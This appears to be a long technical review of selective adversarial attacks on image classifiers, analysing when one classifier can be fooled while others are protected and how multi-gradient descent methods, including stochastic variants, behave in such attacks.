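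If two classifiers' weight vectors are linearly dependent, a selective attack can be impossible however large the perturbation. Suppose a model estimates a person's age as 40x₁ + 30x₂, which gives 45 for the image (0.6, 0.7). One classifier reports whether the estimate is at least 30, and another whether it is at least 40. Their weight vectors are identical, so every perturbation changes both scores by the same amount. To make "at least 30" wrong and keep "at least 40" right, the attacker would need an estimate that is both below 30 and at least 40. The opposite attack is easy, because any estimate from 30 up to just under 40 makes "at least 40" wrong and keeps "at least 30" right.

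The age example shows that it can be possible to attack one classifier and protect another even when both have the same weights. The attack is possible whenever the image reaches the attacked classifier's boundary before the protected one's. Belavadi and colleagues' claim that selective attacks are impossible on "strictly coupled" classifiers is therefore too strong, at least if coupling means having the same weights. When the weights are exactly opposite, protection can require no extra perturbation.

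The general rule follows from a standard result about systems of linear inequalities. If every classifier is right on the clean image, an attack is impossible exactly when some combination of the attacked classifiers, with nonnegative coefficients that aren't all zero, has the same label-signed weight vector as some nonnegative combination of the protected classifiers and at least as large a signed score. Any perturbation changes the two combinations' scores by the same amount, so the attacked one can't reach zero while the protected one is still positive. The protected combination may be empty, which covers attacked classifiers that conflict with each other. For example, no attack can make "at least 40" and "under 50" both wrong for a person of 45.

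Exact dependence between trained classifiers is probably rare. Near dependence is a more realistic worry, and it increases the perturbation a selective attack needs, by a factor of seven at a cosine of 0.99.

### A test on handwritten digits

Belavadi and colleagues tried their programs on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained three linear support vector machines, a standard type of classifier: one to detect even digits, one to detect digits of at least 5, and one to detect zeros. They then attacked 200 randomly chosen test images.

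An attack using the L1 program targeted "at least 5" and "zero" and protected "even". Recall, the share of actual positives that a classifier finds, fell to 0% on both targets. Accuracy on "at least 5" fell from 88.5% to below 20%, but accuracy on "zero" fell only from 98% to just below 90%. Accuracy understates the damage to "zero" because only about one digit in ten is a zero, so a classifier can miss every zero in the sample and still be right about 90% of the time. Accuracy and recall on "even" rose slightly.

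The L∞ program gave similar results with the same attacked and protected sets. When the researchers used the L2 program to attack "even" and "at least 5" and protect "zero", the protected accuracy rose again. In the preprint, Belavadi and colleagues also succeeded in attacking one classifier while protecting two, and in attacking all three at once.

This result is unsurprising. The programs minimize the perturbation but set no upper limit on it, and three weight vectors over 784 pixels are almost certainly independent, which guarantees a solution for every image. It would be more useful to know how much the protection increased the size of the perturbations, but Belavadi and colleagues don't report perturbation sizes for this test. The preprint does describe noticeable noise in images from the L1 attack on "even", and the CCS paper says that the L∞ changes look more aggressive still.

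An exact solution should also make every attacked prediction wrong, reducing accuracy to zero. Accuracy on "zero" was nearly 90%, so almost all the other digits were still classified correctly. Belavadi and colleagues describe a variant of the program that attacks only positive examples, which would produce this pattern. It wouldn't explain the result for "at least 5", where about half the digits are negative examples and accuracy still fell below 20%. Another possible cause is that the smallest attack puts an image exactly on the decision boundary, where the predicted class depends on rounding and how ties are handled. Requiring the attack to move each image slightly past the boundary would have prevented this.

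The linear programs don't use the flipped-label loss, so the rise in protected accuracy is further evidence that over-protection doesn't depend on that loss. The programs require each protected classifier to give the true label, so they correct any mistakes it made on the clean images.

### Do shared features set the limit?

Belavadi and colleagues explain the limits of selective attacks in terms of features, which for an image are its pixels. They computed SHAP values, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, and found that the important pixels for different classifiers partly overlap. An attacker, they argue, should change the pixels that matter to the attacked classifier and avoid those that also matter to a protected one. From this they draw two conclusions about larger sets:

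- With several attacked classifiers, the attacker can use only the features that all of them share. If a protected classifier relies on all of those features too, protection is impossible.
- With several protected classifiers, the attacker has to avoid every feature that any of them uses. If that leaves none of the attacked classifier's features, the attack is impossible.

The restriction to shared features does not hold for linear classifiers. If one attacked classifier uses only pixel 1 and another uses only pixel 2, they have no features in common, yet the attacker can fool both by changing both pixels.

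An experiment by Perdomo and Singer comes close to testing this. They trained five linear classifiers to tell the digits 0, 1 and 2 apart, and blanked out a random 75% of the pixels for each classifier. On average, fewer than one of the 784 pixels was available to all five. For each image, they then looked for a single perturbation, with an L2 norm of at most 1.3, that would fool as many of the classifiers as possible. Mean accuracy fell to 12% on 100 images that all five had originally classified correctly. An attack that depended on features shared by all five would have had almost no pixels to perturb.

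The same experiment supports the other half of the argument, that separate features make protection easy. When Perdomo and Singer aimed the attack at one classifier, mean accuracy across the five was 80%, as it would be if the target failed and the other four stayed correct. All five classifiers learned the same task, and the attack had no protected set, so the other four were preserved without any attempt to protect them.

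An attack can be possible even when protected classifiers use all of the attacked classifier's features, because changes to different pixels can offset each other. For example, if u_a = (0.8, 0.6) and u_p = (0.6, 0.8), both classifiers rely heavily on both pixels. Darkening pixel 1 by 0.8 units and brightening pixel 2 by 0.6 units lowers the attacked score by 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 units, while the protected score changes by −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Because the cosine between u_a and u_p is 0.96, the smallest L2 change with no slack is 3.6 times as large as without protection.

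The feature argument is more useful as a rough guide to how large a perturbation a selective attack needs. Classifiers that depend on the same pixels in the same way have a small angle between their label-signed weight vectors, so attacking one while protecting the other takes a large perturbation, which a tight budget can rule out in practice. But a list of important pixels leaves out the signs and relative sizes of the weights, which determine whether changes can cancel.

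Belavadi and colleagues are right that larger sets make the attacker's job harder, because each classifier added to either set adds a condition, and an extra condition can never shrink the smallest perturbation that works. Megyeri and colleagues saw the same tendency in deep networks, where attacking six image classifiers together took larger changes than attacking three of them. But they still found a perturbation for every image they tried, even when each of the six had to give its own randomly chosen wrong label, and the average change was less than 1% per pixel value. They required every network to fail, so their results don't measure how much harder protecting some networks makes the attack, but they do show that one small perturbation can meet six separate conditions.

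## How does steepest descent find a step that serves both aims?

For linear classifiers, the smallest selective attack is a weighted sum of gradients, with weights that depend on the image. Deep networks have no such exact solution, but an attacker can work out new weights at every step. Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, gave a general method for this that needs no weights from the user. At each step, it looks for a direction that improves every objective, and it stops when there is none.

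### The problem and its dual

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients, with respect to the pixels, of the two quantities to minimise: the negative attacked loss and the protected loss. A small step d changes the first quantity by about g₁·d and the second by about g₂·d, so a negative number is an improvement. The method chooses the step that solves

minimise over d: max( g₁·d, g₂·d ) + ½‖d‖².

The maximum scores a step by its effect on whichever objective does worse. The second term penalises the step's length. Without it, doubling a step that improves both objectives would always double the improvement, so there would be no best step. The penalty also guarantees exactly one solution, as *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) notes.

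This problem has as many unknowns as the image has pixel values, but its dual has only one per objective. The larger of two numbers is also the largest weighted average of them, so the maximum can become a choice of weights λ₁ and λ₂. For any given weights, let v = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂. The best step is then −v, with a score of −½‖v‖². The worst case for the attacker is the pair of weights that makes this score highest, which is the pair that makes v shortest:

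minimise ‖λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂‖² subject to λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 and λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0.

The multi-gradient v is the shortest allowed combination of the gradients g₁ and g₂, and −v is the steepest common descent direction. If g₁ and g₂ are arrows from the origin, the allowed combinations form the line segment between their tips, and v is the point on that segment nearest the origin. Every other point on the segment extends at least as far in the direction of v as v does, so g₁·v and g₂·v are both at least ‖v‖². A small step along −v therefore lowers both objectives at that rate or faster. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of objectives.

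For two objectives there is a formula, which Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, give for gradients at an obtuse angle:

λ₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², λ₂ = 1 − λ₁.

If the gradients point in roughly the same direction and one is much shorter, the formula can give a weight below 0 or above 1. The shorter gradient then gets all the weight.

The attacker also uses v to decide when to stop. When v is zero, no small step improves both objectives, so the image is Pareto stationary. With two objectives, this means that one gradient is zero or that the two point in exactly opposite directions. The computed v will rarely be exactly zero, so in practice the attacker stops when ‖v‖ is small enough. Liu and Vicente (2021) call this length a natural stopping criterion in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, which extends the method to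 gradients estimated from samples.

Machine-learning researchers usually call the method MGDA, after Désidéri's 2012 paper *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, which followed a 2009 research report. Désidéri probably rediscovered the method independently, since none of the paper's five references is by Fliege and Svaiter. The idea may be older still, because *Holder continuity of the steepest descent direction for multiobjective optimization* (2018) credits the definition to Mukai as well as to Fliege and Svaiter.

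### One step, worked out

Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient of the negative attacked loss is (3, 0), and the gradient of the protected loss is (−1, 1). Darkening pixel 1 raises the attacked loss, as intended, but also raises the protected loss. Darkening pixel 2 lowers the protected loss without affecting the attacked loss.

An equal-weight sum of the objectives has gradient (2, 1), so the attacker steps along −(2, 1). The negative attacked loss then falls at a rate of 6, which helps the attack, but the protected loss rises at a rate of (−1) × (−2) + 1 × (−1) = 1, which worsens the protected prediction.

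The common step is calculated from g₁·g₂ = −3, ‖g₂‖² = 2 and ‖g₁ − g₂‖² = 17. The weights are (2 + 3)/17 = 5/17 on the attack and 12/17 on protection, so the step is −(3/17, 12/17). It darkens pixel 2 four times as much as pixel 1 and lowers both objectives at a rate of 9/17.

These steps have different lengths, but PGD under an L2 budget rescales every step to the same length, so they should be compared by progress per unit of length. The sum lowers the negative attacked loss by 2.68 per unit, and the common step lowers it by 0.73. Requiring both objectives to improve therefore slows the attack by almost three quarters.

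The protected loss doesn't have to fall if the protected prediction is already right. A step along −(1, 1) keeps the protected loss constant, to first order, and still lowers the negative attacked loss by 2.12 per unit length. The common step gives up most of this progress to improve the protected prediction, which the attacker may not want and which is also likely to cause over-protection.

### What signs and projections do to the guarantee

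Both objectives are guaranteed to fall only if the step is small enough and points exactly along −v. Hoang and colleagues show that if no objective's gradient changes faster than some rate L as the image moves, a step of −ηv lowers every objective as long as η is below 2/L. PGD instead takes a step of fixed length α, so it is guaranteed to lower both only while α is below 2‖v‖/L. Near a Pareto stationary point, v shrinks and the fixed step becomes too long. Rescaling the step to length α also hides the shrinking of v, which signals when to stop, so an attacker who wants to use that signal has to check the length of v before rescaling.

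L∞ attacks change the direction too, because they keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient. This is sound for one objective. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) explains that the sign step is the steepest descent step when length is measured by the largest pixel change. With two objectives, however, taking signs can produce a step that no longer reduces both losses. The common step −(3/17, 12/17) becomes −(1, 1), along which the protected loss no longer falls to first order. The step from the plain sum, −(2, 1), also becomes −(1, 1), so in this example the attacker gains nothing by solving for the weights.

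Taking the sign of the common step can even increase one of the objectives. If the protected gradient were (−2, 1), the common step would be −(3/26, 15/26) and both objectives would fall at a rate of 9/26. The sign version is again −(1, 1), which raises the protected loss at a rate of 1.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, built an attack that solves for the weights at each step, with an extra term that favours goals not yet met. Under an L∞ constraint, it then steps along the sign of the combined gradient. All its goals are attacks, such as fooling several models at once, so it has no loss to protect. The sign step can still hinder one goal while advancing another.

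An attacker can avoid the problem by measuring length with the L∞ norm from the start. *A Memetic Procedure for Global Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) writes the search for a common direction as a linear program:

minimise β subject to −1 ≤ dₖ ≤ 1 for every pixel k, and gⱼ·d ≤ β for every objective j.

In the original example, steepest descent gives the step −(1/4, 1), which lowers both objectives at a rate of 3/4. This step changes pixel 1 by only a quarter of the maximum. A sign step can't do that, because it changes each pixel by the maximum, or not at all if the gradient entry is zero.

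Projecting the perturbation back into the budget can also make a step worsen one of the objectives. Add a third pixel to the example, with gradients (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0.5). The common step is −(5/23, 16/23, 8/23), and both objectives fall at a rate of 15/23. If pixel 2 is already as dark as the budget allows, projection cancels the change to that pixel and leaves −(5/23, 0, 8/23), which raises the protected loss at a rate of 1/23. Under an L2 budget, projection acts on the whole perturbation. For small steps it removes the part of the step that points straight out of the budget, which can have the same effect.

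A constrained version of the method considers only steps that stay within the budget. In the three-pixel example it finds −(3/65, 0, 24/65), which lowers both objectives at a rate of 9/65 and which projecting the unconstrained step did not find. For problems with constraints, Fliege and Svaiter proposed a separate "feasible descent direction" method, while *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions* (2014) extends the shortest-vector calculation by adding the outward directions at the edge of the allowed region to the gradients. This removes the part of a step that would leave the region.

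Sometimes the budget rules out every step that serves both aims. If there are only two pixels and pixel 2 is at its limit, darkening pixel 1 harms protection and brightening it harms the attack, so the constrained method stops. Ordinary projection would continue along −(3/17, 0), which helps the attack at a rate of 9/17 but raises the protected loss at a rate of 3/17. An attacker might well prefer that if the model is confident in the protected prediction.

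### Stopping before the attack succeeds

The method can stop before the attacked prediction is wrong, because the stopping test doesn't check for this. In the earlier example, the attack tries to fool the "at least 40" classifier and protect the "at least 30" classifier, and both use the same age estimate of 45. A successful attack exists, but lowering the estimate makes the protected classifier less sure of its correct answer, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. This makes the clean image Pareto stationary, so the method stops there without taking a step.

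The fault lies in the method's requirement. In an exact run with small enough steps, the protected loss never rises above its clean value. The run therefore satisfies the limit that Guo and colleagues set for their protected tasks, but it also prevents the attacker from using any of the slack in a confident protected prediction. For linear classifiers with similar weights, using that slack reduced the necessary perturbation from large to modest.

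A Pareto stationary point doesn't have to be Pareto optimal. Vári-Kakas and colleagues constructed two objectives that are both minimised at (0, 1), and the second is also at its minimum everywhere on a circle. Standard MGDA got close to the circle and stalled. On the circle the second gradient is zero, so the shortest combination of the gradients puts all the weight on the second objective and gives no step, although moving round the circle would improve the first objective without worsening the second.

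This matters for losses that are zero when a protected prediction is safe. On a clean image with a safe margin, the gradient of such a loss is exactly zero, so MGDA stops before the attack begins. The attacker has to leave an objective out of the calculation whenever its loss is zero.

### No choice of trade-off

When the method does run until no common step remains, the attacker can't choose where on the Pareto front it ends, because that depends on the starting image and the step sizes. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that MGDA can converge to any point of the Pareto set and often learns much more slowly than other methods. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism for language model training, where a user may care more about one objective than another. In a selective attack, the method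 can end at a point where the attacked prediction is still right.

Several variants restore some control. *PMGDA* (2024) builds a preference into MGDA. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) chooses the step with the best worst-case improvement among those close to the average gradient. A setting c, between 0 and 1, controls how far the step may stray from that average. At c = 0, the step is the average gradient itself. In the two-pixel example, the protected loss stops rising once c reaches about 0.32.

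| Step | Fall in negative attacked loss, per unit length | Change in protected loss, per unit length |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 2.68 | +0.45 |
| Protected loss held level | 2.12 | 0 |
| CAGrad with c = 0.5 | 1.68 | −0.27 |
| MGDA with gradients scaled to length 1 | 1.15 | −0.54 |
| Standard MGDA | 0.73 | −0.73 |

No row is best in both columns. Standard MGDA has the best worst case, but a selective attacker will usually prefer a row nearer the top, because small increases in protected loss are harmless until a prediction changes.

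### Sensitivity to gradient size

MGDA gives more weight to the objective with the smaller gradient, whereas in a weighted sum a small gradient adds little to the total.

Shrinking the protected gradient in the example a hundredfold, to (−0.01, 0.01), raises the protected objective's weight from 12/17 to 0.997, even though the direction that best protects the prediction hasn't changed and the attack gradient is still (3, 0). Nearly the whole step then goes into darkening pixel 2, and attack progress per unit length drops from 0.73 to 0.01. An equal-weight sum of the same gradients would be almost a pure attack.

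The cross-entropy can easily produce gradients this unequal: the gradient is tiny for a protected prediction that is safe and large for an attacked prediction that has already flipped. MGDA would then use most of each step on the protected prediction, which needs the least help. Bui and colleagues found a related problem when they applied MGDA directly to attacks on several models. One task tended to dominate, and the others suffered.

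A simple remedy is to scale both gradients to length 1 before computing the weights. The step then makes equal angles with the two gradients, and multiplying either loss by a constant doesn't change it. On the test problem with the circle, Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that this version reached the shared best point in 319 steps, compared with 1,201 for the equal-weight sum. One weakness is that it treats a nearly finished objective as just as urgent as one that has hardly started.

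Vári-Kakas and colleagues' own method, which divides each gradient by the current loss when computing the weights, took 265 steps. This division doesn't transfer directly to a selective attack because it assumes that each loss has a minimum near zero, whereas the negative attacked loss starts near zero and can fall without limit.

### What Belavadi and colleagues implemented

Belavadi and colleagues cite Fliege and Svaiter and give both the steepest-descent problem and its dual, but their attack solves neither. They preset the weights instead of searching for the best ones, "for simplicity and efficiency". Every weight is 1 in the main experiments, and a later test of other weights also keeps each pair of weights fixed throughout the attack.

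With preset weights, the attack simply minimizes a weighted sum of the objectives. Belavadi and colleagues still call its direction a "negative multi-gradient", but this direction is not guaranteed to lower both objectives. In the worked example, it is the step −(2, 1), which raises the protected loss. They also say they set the weights to 1 following a suggestion by Fliege and Svaiter. This is hard to reconcile with Fliege and Svaiter's method, which is designed to need no weights from the user. Its dual computes new weights at each step and makes them add up to 1.

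The flipped-label loss makes the difference larger. If both classifiers start out 99% sure of the true label, the attacked and protected gradients have strengths of 0.01 and 0.99, so in the two-pixel example they are (0.03, 0) and (−0.99, 0.99). The preset weights produce the step (0.96, −0.99), which brightens pixel 1 and makes the attacked classifier more confident in the right answer. MGDA would give the attack a weight of 0.985, and its step, about −(0.0146, 0.0150), would make progress on both aims. Later, when the attacked probability has fallen to 0.01 and both strengths are 0.99, the preset weights instead push the protected prediction towards the wrong label.

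Efficiency is a weak reason for not solving the dual here. The classifiers are separate networks, so even the weighted sum requires a backward pass through each of them. Once the attacker has the gradients, finding two weights takes a few dot products and a division, and finding four takes a very small quadratic program. Skipping the dual would save meaningful computation in a multi-task network with a shared backbone, where a weighted sum needs only one backward pass through the backbone and MGDA in its standard form needs one for each objective.

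Solving for the weights might not have improved the attack overall, given how slowly the common step can advance. The accuracies that Belavadi and colleagues report are for a fixed weighted sum, so they don't show whether steepest common descent works for selective attacks.

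## What changes when the gradients are estimated from samples?

In a white-box attack on one image and a fixed set of models, a backward pass through each model gives its exact gradient. Other attackers use estimates. A universal perturbation must work on many images, so each of its losses is an average over all of them, and attackers usually estimate the gradient from a small batch to save time. A sticker meant to fool a car's camera must work from many angles and in different light, so its designer averages over random transformations of the image and can try only a few at each step. A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the image slightly in random directions and querying the model after each change.

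All these attackers minimise averages of the form fᵢ(δ) = E[fᵢ(δ, z)], where z is the random choice of images in the batch, transformations or query directions. A gradient estimate is unbiased if it equals the true gradient on average. Random batches and random transformations give unbiased estimates. Queries usually add a small bias, because they measure the effect of a finite change in δ.

### The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm

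Liu and Vicente analyse a version of steepest common descent that works with such estimates. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random sample z.
2. Use it to estimate the gradient of every objective.
3. Find the nonnegative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted combination of the estimates as short as possible. Call this combination g.
4. Move from δ to δ − αg, where α is the step size.
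5. If the result is outside the allowed region, return to the nearest point inside it.

The third step solves the same small problem as before, with estimates in place of the true gradients. The allowed region can be any closed convex set, which covers both L2 and L∞ budgets.

The length of g no longer shows when to stop, because a g estimated from samples can be long or short by chance. Liu and Vicente see no good stopping test and suggest setting a maximum number of steps instead.

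Their analysis also assumes that the attacker uses g as it is. L∞ attacks usually keep only the signs of its entries, which can produce wrong steps even with one objective. If an estimate for some pixel is +3 a quarter of the time and −0.8 otherwise, its mean is +0.15, but its sign is negative three quarters of the time, so sign steps move that pixel the wrong way on average.

### Why unbiased gradients give a biased direction

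Suppose the image has a single pixel. The gradient of the first objective is always 1. The estimated gradient of the second is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true gradient is 0. Weighted averages of the true gradients range from 0 to 1. The shortest is 0, so the exact method stops.

In the sampled method, when the second estimate is +1, both estimates are 1 and so is every combination of them. When it is −1, the combinations range from −1 to 1, and the shortest is 0. The result is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 0.5. Although both estimates are unbiased, the method keeps moving away from a point where it should stay. If the second objective is a protected loss at its minimum, this drift will raise that loss.

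The bias arises because the weights are computed from the same sample as the gradients, so noise in the sample affects both. Larger batches reduce the bias. With 100 samples per step, the average in this example falls from 0.5 to about 0.04. Liu and Vicente drew 10,000 batches of each size from two sets of 3,000 artificial gradients and also found that the bias shrank as the batches grew. It disappeared when a batch covered the whole set.

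In the one-pixel example, the sampled combination always equals the plain average of the two estimates. The noise has turned the method into the equal-weight sum that it was supposed to improve on. Something similar happens with many pixels. In the earlier two-pixel example, the attack gradient was (3, 0), the protected gradient was (−1, 1), and the exact method gave the attack a weight of 5/17, or 0.29. Now add independent noise of squared length s² to each estimate, spread thinly over thousands of other pixels. The noise lengthens both estimates but hardly affects their dot product, so the attack's weight becomes roughly

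(5 + s²) / (17 + 2s²),

which approaches 1/2 as the noise grows. At s² = 9, where the noise is as long as the attack gradient itself, the weight reaches 0.4. Beyond that, the average step raises the protected loss. A batch of b images divides s² by b, so if one image gives s² = 900, the attacker needs more than 100 images per step before the method protects anything.

A fixed weighted sum has no such bias at any batch size, because its weights don't depend on the sample. Preset weights are therefore easier to justify for universal perturbations than for the single-image attacks in which Belavadi and colleagues used them.

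The bias also arises with combinations other than the shortest one. *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (2024) cites work from 2022 that analyses how conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) can also fail to converge when the gradients are sampled.

### Convergence rates and growing batches

Liu and Vicente show that after k steps, the remaining gap in a weighted sum of the objectives is of order 1/√k if the objectives are convex and 1/k if they are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Reducing the gap tenfold thus takes a hundred times as many steps in the convex case and ten times as many in the strongly convex case. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on one objective has the same rates.

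The result is weaker than it looks, because the weights change at every step and their final values aren't known in advance. The theorem therefore compares weighted sums with different weights, and the "gap" isn't guaranteed to be positive. To prove that the method approaches a particular Pareto optimal point, Liu and Vicente have to assume that the intermediate weights are already good enough substitutes for the final ones.

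They also require the average error of each gradient estimate to shrink in proportion to the step size α. The error of an average over b samples falls as 1/√b, so the batch has to grow as 1/α². In the convex case, α shrinks as 1/√k at step k, so the batch grows in proportion to k. An attacker who starts with a batch of one image and takes 1,000 steps then needs about 500,000 sample gradients for each objective. In the strongly convex case, α shrinks as 1/k, the batch grows as k², and the same 1,000 steps need over 300 million. For a universal perturbation built from a fixed set of images, the batch can stop growing once it covers the whole set, since the gradients are then exact.

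Only some of the other assumptions hold for an attack on a deep network. The allowed region has to be bounded, and the perturbation budget ensures that it is. Convexity fails even for a linear classifier under the usual losses, because the cross-entropy is convex in δ and the negative attacked loss is therefore concave. Minimising the loss on the wrong label would fix this for a linear binary classifier, but not for a deep one. The gradients also have to change gradually as the image changes, but they can jump in networks built from rectified linear units, which have a kink at zero.

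Liu and Vicente's remaining assumption is that the weights change at most in proportion to changes in the gradients. This fails whether or not the gradients come from a neural network. For the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the shortest combination is the first gradient, so it gets all the weight. If the second gradient changes to (0.9999, 0.01), nearly all the weight moves to it, and the combination moves by 0.01, a hundred times as far as the second gradient did.

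Huang and Chen (2026) prove in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* that this square-root behaviour (0.01 is the square root of 0.0001) is the worst case for the direction. When the gradients are well separated, the direction changes only in proportion to the change in the gradients. Their method therefore solves for the weights when the estimates are far apart and uses fixed weights when they nearly coincide. This instability is probably a smaller problem for selective attackers than the bias, because conflicting gradients are far apart unless both are very short.

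Liu and Vicente left non-convex objectives to future work. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (Chen, 2026) settles much of that case for the unmodified algorithm. With a constant step size and batches that grow in proportion to the step number, the squared length of the shortest combination of true gradients falls as 1/T over T steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof, whose strategy ChatGPT 5.4 produced, avoids the unstable weights by tracking only the length of the shortest combination, which never changes by more than the gradients do. In the example above, the length changes by about 0.00005.

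Chen's theorem drops the assumptions about convexity and the weights, but it still requires smooth gradients. It has no constraint set, so it doesn't cover an attack with a budget. It guarantees only approximate Pareto stationarity at a step picked at random from the run, which doesn't ensure that the attack succeeds.

### Correcting the bias with small batches

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, keep the batch size fixed and give the algorithm a memory. For each objective, the method stores a running estimate yᵢ of the gradient and moves it a little towards each new sample hᵢ:

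yᵢ ← yᵢ + β(hᵢ − yᵢ).

It then computes the weights and the step from the running estimates. In the one-pixel example with β = 0.01 and one sample per step, the second running estimate stays close to its true value of 0, and the average direction falls from 0.5 to about 0.03. The running estimates lag behind the current gradients because they include samples from earlier perturbations, so the attacker has to change the perturbation slowly enough for them to keep up.

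For non-convex objectives, Fernando and colleagues prove that the squared length of the shortest combination falls at least as fast as K^(−1/12) over K steps. At that rate, a tenfold reduction could take a trillion times as many steps, so the result guarantees almost nothing in practice. If the losses are bounded, the rate improves to K^(−1/2), and a hundred times as many steps are enough for the same reduction. In a small test problem with noisy gradients, their method reached the Pareto front from every starting point, while the uncorrected stochastic method and CAGrad missed it from some.

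A related method from 2022 smooths the weights instead of the gradients over time. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), the method's convergence analysis also relies on bounded losses. Attackers can meet this condition more easily than people who train networks, since a continuous loss can't grow without limit within a fixed perturbation budget.

*Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (Xiao, Ban and Ji, 2023) removes the bias by drawing separate samples. Gradual updates to the weights require products of gradients, and multiplying two estimates from the same sample gives a biased result because they share the same noise. In the one-pixel example, the second gradient's true square is 0, but the square of every estimate is 1. Multiplying two independent estimates gives +1 or −1 with equal chance, which averages to 0. The method uses two independent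 samples to update the weights and a third to take the step, so the noise in the step doesn't affect the weights.

Their method also lets the user choose a trade-off, which standard steepest descent does not. The user sets a strength μ and a fixed weighted sum of the objectives, whose gradient is g₀. At each step, the method chooses a second set of weights to make the weighted combination of the objectives' gradients plus μg₀ as short as possible, then steps against that total. At μ = 0 this is ordinary steepest common descent, and for large μ it nearly follows the fixed sum. A selective attacker could choose g₀ to favour the attack and use the second set of weights to limit the harm to protected predictions.

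For non-convex losses and small fixed batches, Xiao and colleagues prove a convergence rate of T^(−1/2), assuming bounded gradients but not bounded losses. This guarantee does little to ensure that each step resembles the true common descent direction. If the attacker also wants that resemblance, a tenfold gain in accuracy takes up to a million times as many samples, instead of a hundred times as many.

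They also offer a version that estimates only a random subset of the gradients at each step. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks, it ran about 1.4 times as fast as the full version, with a success rate of 82% compared with 84%. An attacker with many separate models could save backward passes the same way.

Experiments on network training give some idea of how much these corrections help. Xiao and colleagues compared methods for training one network to segment street scenes and estimate depth, and measured the average loss of performance relative to a separate network for each task. The loss was 44.1% for standard MGDA, 22.6% for equal weights, 9.9% for the method of Fernando and colleagues and 7.8% for their own. But a simpler method that weights each task by its estimated uncertainty lost only 5.9%. So correcting the bias seems to help MGDA a great deal without making it the best choice. These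 networks were also trained to do well on both tasks, whereas a selective attacker wants one task to fail.

### A method with a built-in budget

*An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) presents the algorithm that best fits a perturbation budget. It works on any closed convex set and takes little computation on sets such as boxes and Euclidean balls, the shapes of L∞ and L2 budgets. Each step finds the best common direction among moves that stay inside the set, so a later projection can't spoil that direction.

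The method fixes one sample of N images or transformations at the start and computes the exact gradients of the average over that sample, so there is no small-batch bias to correct. This requires a pass through the whole sample at every step. The method sets its own step size by multiplying a damping parameter by 1 + ‖p‖² after each step p, so a long step damps later ones more heavily.

Li and colleagues prove that the method comes within ε of Pareto stationarity for the fixed sample in O(1/ε²) steps. The losses need not be convex, but their gradients must again be smooth. As the sample size N grows, the points it finds approach Pareto stationary points of the true averages. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and two objectives, their bound requires at least 240 million samples to keep the gradient error below a tenth of the largest possible gradient with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case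 bound, and real attacks probably need far fewer samples, but only a test on fresh images can show whether a given sample was large enough.

| Analysis | Samples per step | Convex losses required | Allows a budget | Proven progress after k steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Vicente | growing | yes | yes | gap in weighted loss of order 1/√k, or 1/k if strongly convex |
| Chen, same algorithm | growing | no | no | squared length of order 1/k, up to a logarithm |
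| Fernando and colleagues | fixed | no | no | squared length of order k^(−1/12), or k^(−1/2) with bounded losses |
| Xiao and colleagues | fixed | no | no | squared length of order k^(−1/2) |
| Li and colleagues | whole fixed sample | no | yes | squared distance from stationarity of order 1/k, for that sample |

### Finding many trade-offs in one run

Every method in the table ends with a single perturbation, but Liu and Vicente also give a version that approximates the whole Pareto front by keeping a list of candidates. Each round adds slightly altered copies of the candidates to the list, runs a few steps of the stochastic algorithm from every candidate on it, adds the results, and deletes every candidate that another one dominates. Because of the noise, two runs from the same candidate give different results, which helps the search spread out.

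The stochastic version was at least as accurate as the exact-gradient version on six of 13 standard test problems and less accurate on the other seven, usually by a modest amount. Accuracy here means the share of a method's points that remained undominated when both methods' points were pooled. On the stochastic version's worst problem, that share was only 63%, against 98% for exact gradients. None of the problems has more than 30 variables, so the results are weak evidence about images with thousands of pixels.

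In one of their experiments on real data, they split a dataset into a group of 1,182 examples and a group of 61. Ordinary training gave a classifier with 79.4% accuracy on the large group and 23.0% on the small one. The front included a classifier that was better on both groups, with 80.6% and 29.5%, as well as compromises such as 64.5% and 55.7%. Without the front, the first classifier's low accuracy on the small group might have looked like an unavoidable trade-off for its accuracy on the large one.

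Evaluations of selective attacks could have the same limitation. When Belavadi and colleagues attacked gender predictions while protecting glasses predictions, they reported one pair of accuracies, so readers can't tell whether another perturbation within the budget would do better on both. A Pareto front would show how far gender accuracy can fall at each level of glasses accuracy, so researchers could compare two attacks at the same glasses accuracy. It would also help defenders who need to know the worst attack that leaves the protected predictions intact.

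An attacker could instead repeat a weighted sum with many different weights, but no weights select attacks like the imaginary fifth one. Repeating an attack with different limits can also waste effort. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (Liu and Vicente, 2020) applies the list method to fair classification and reports that 70–80% of the points from a competing method with limits were dominated.

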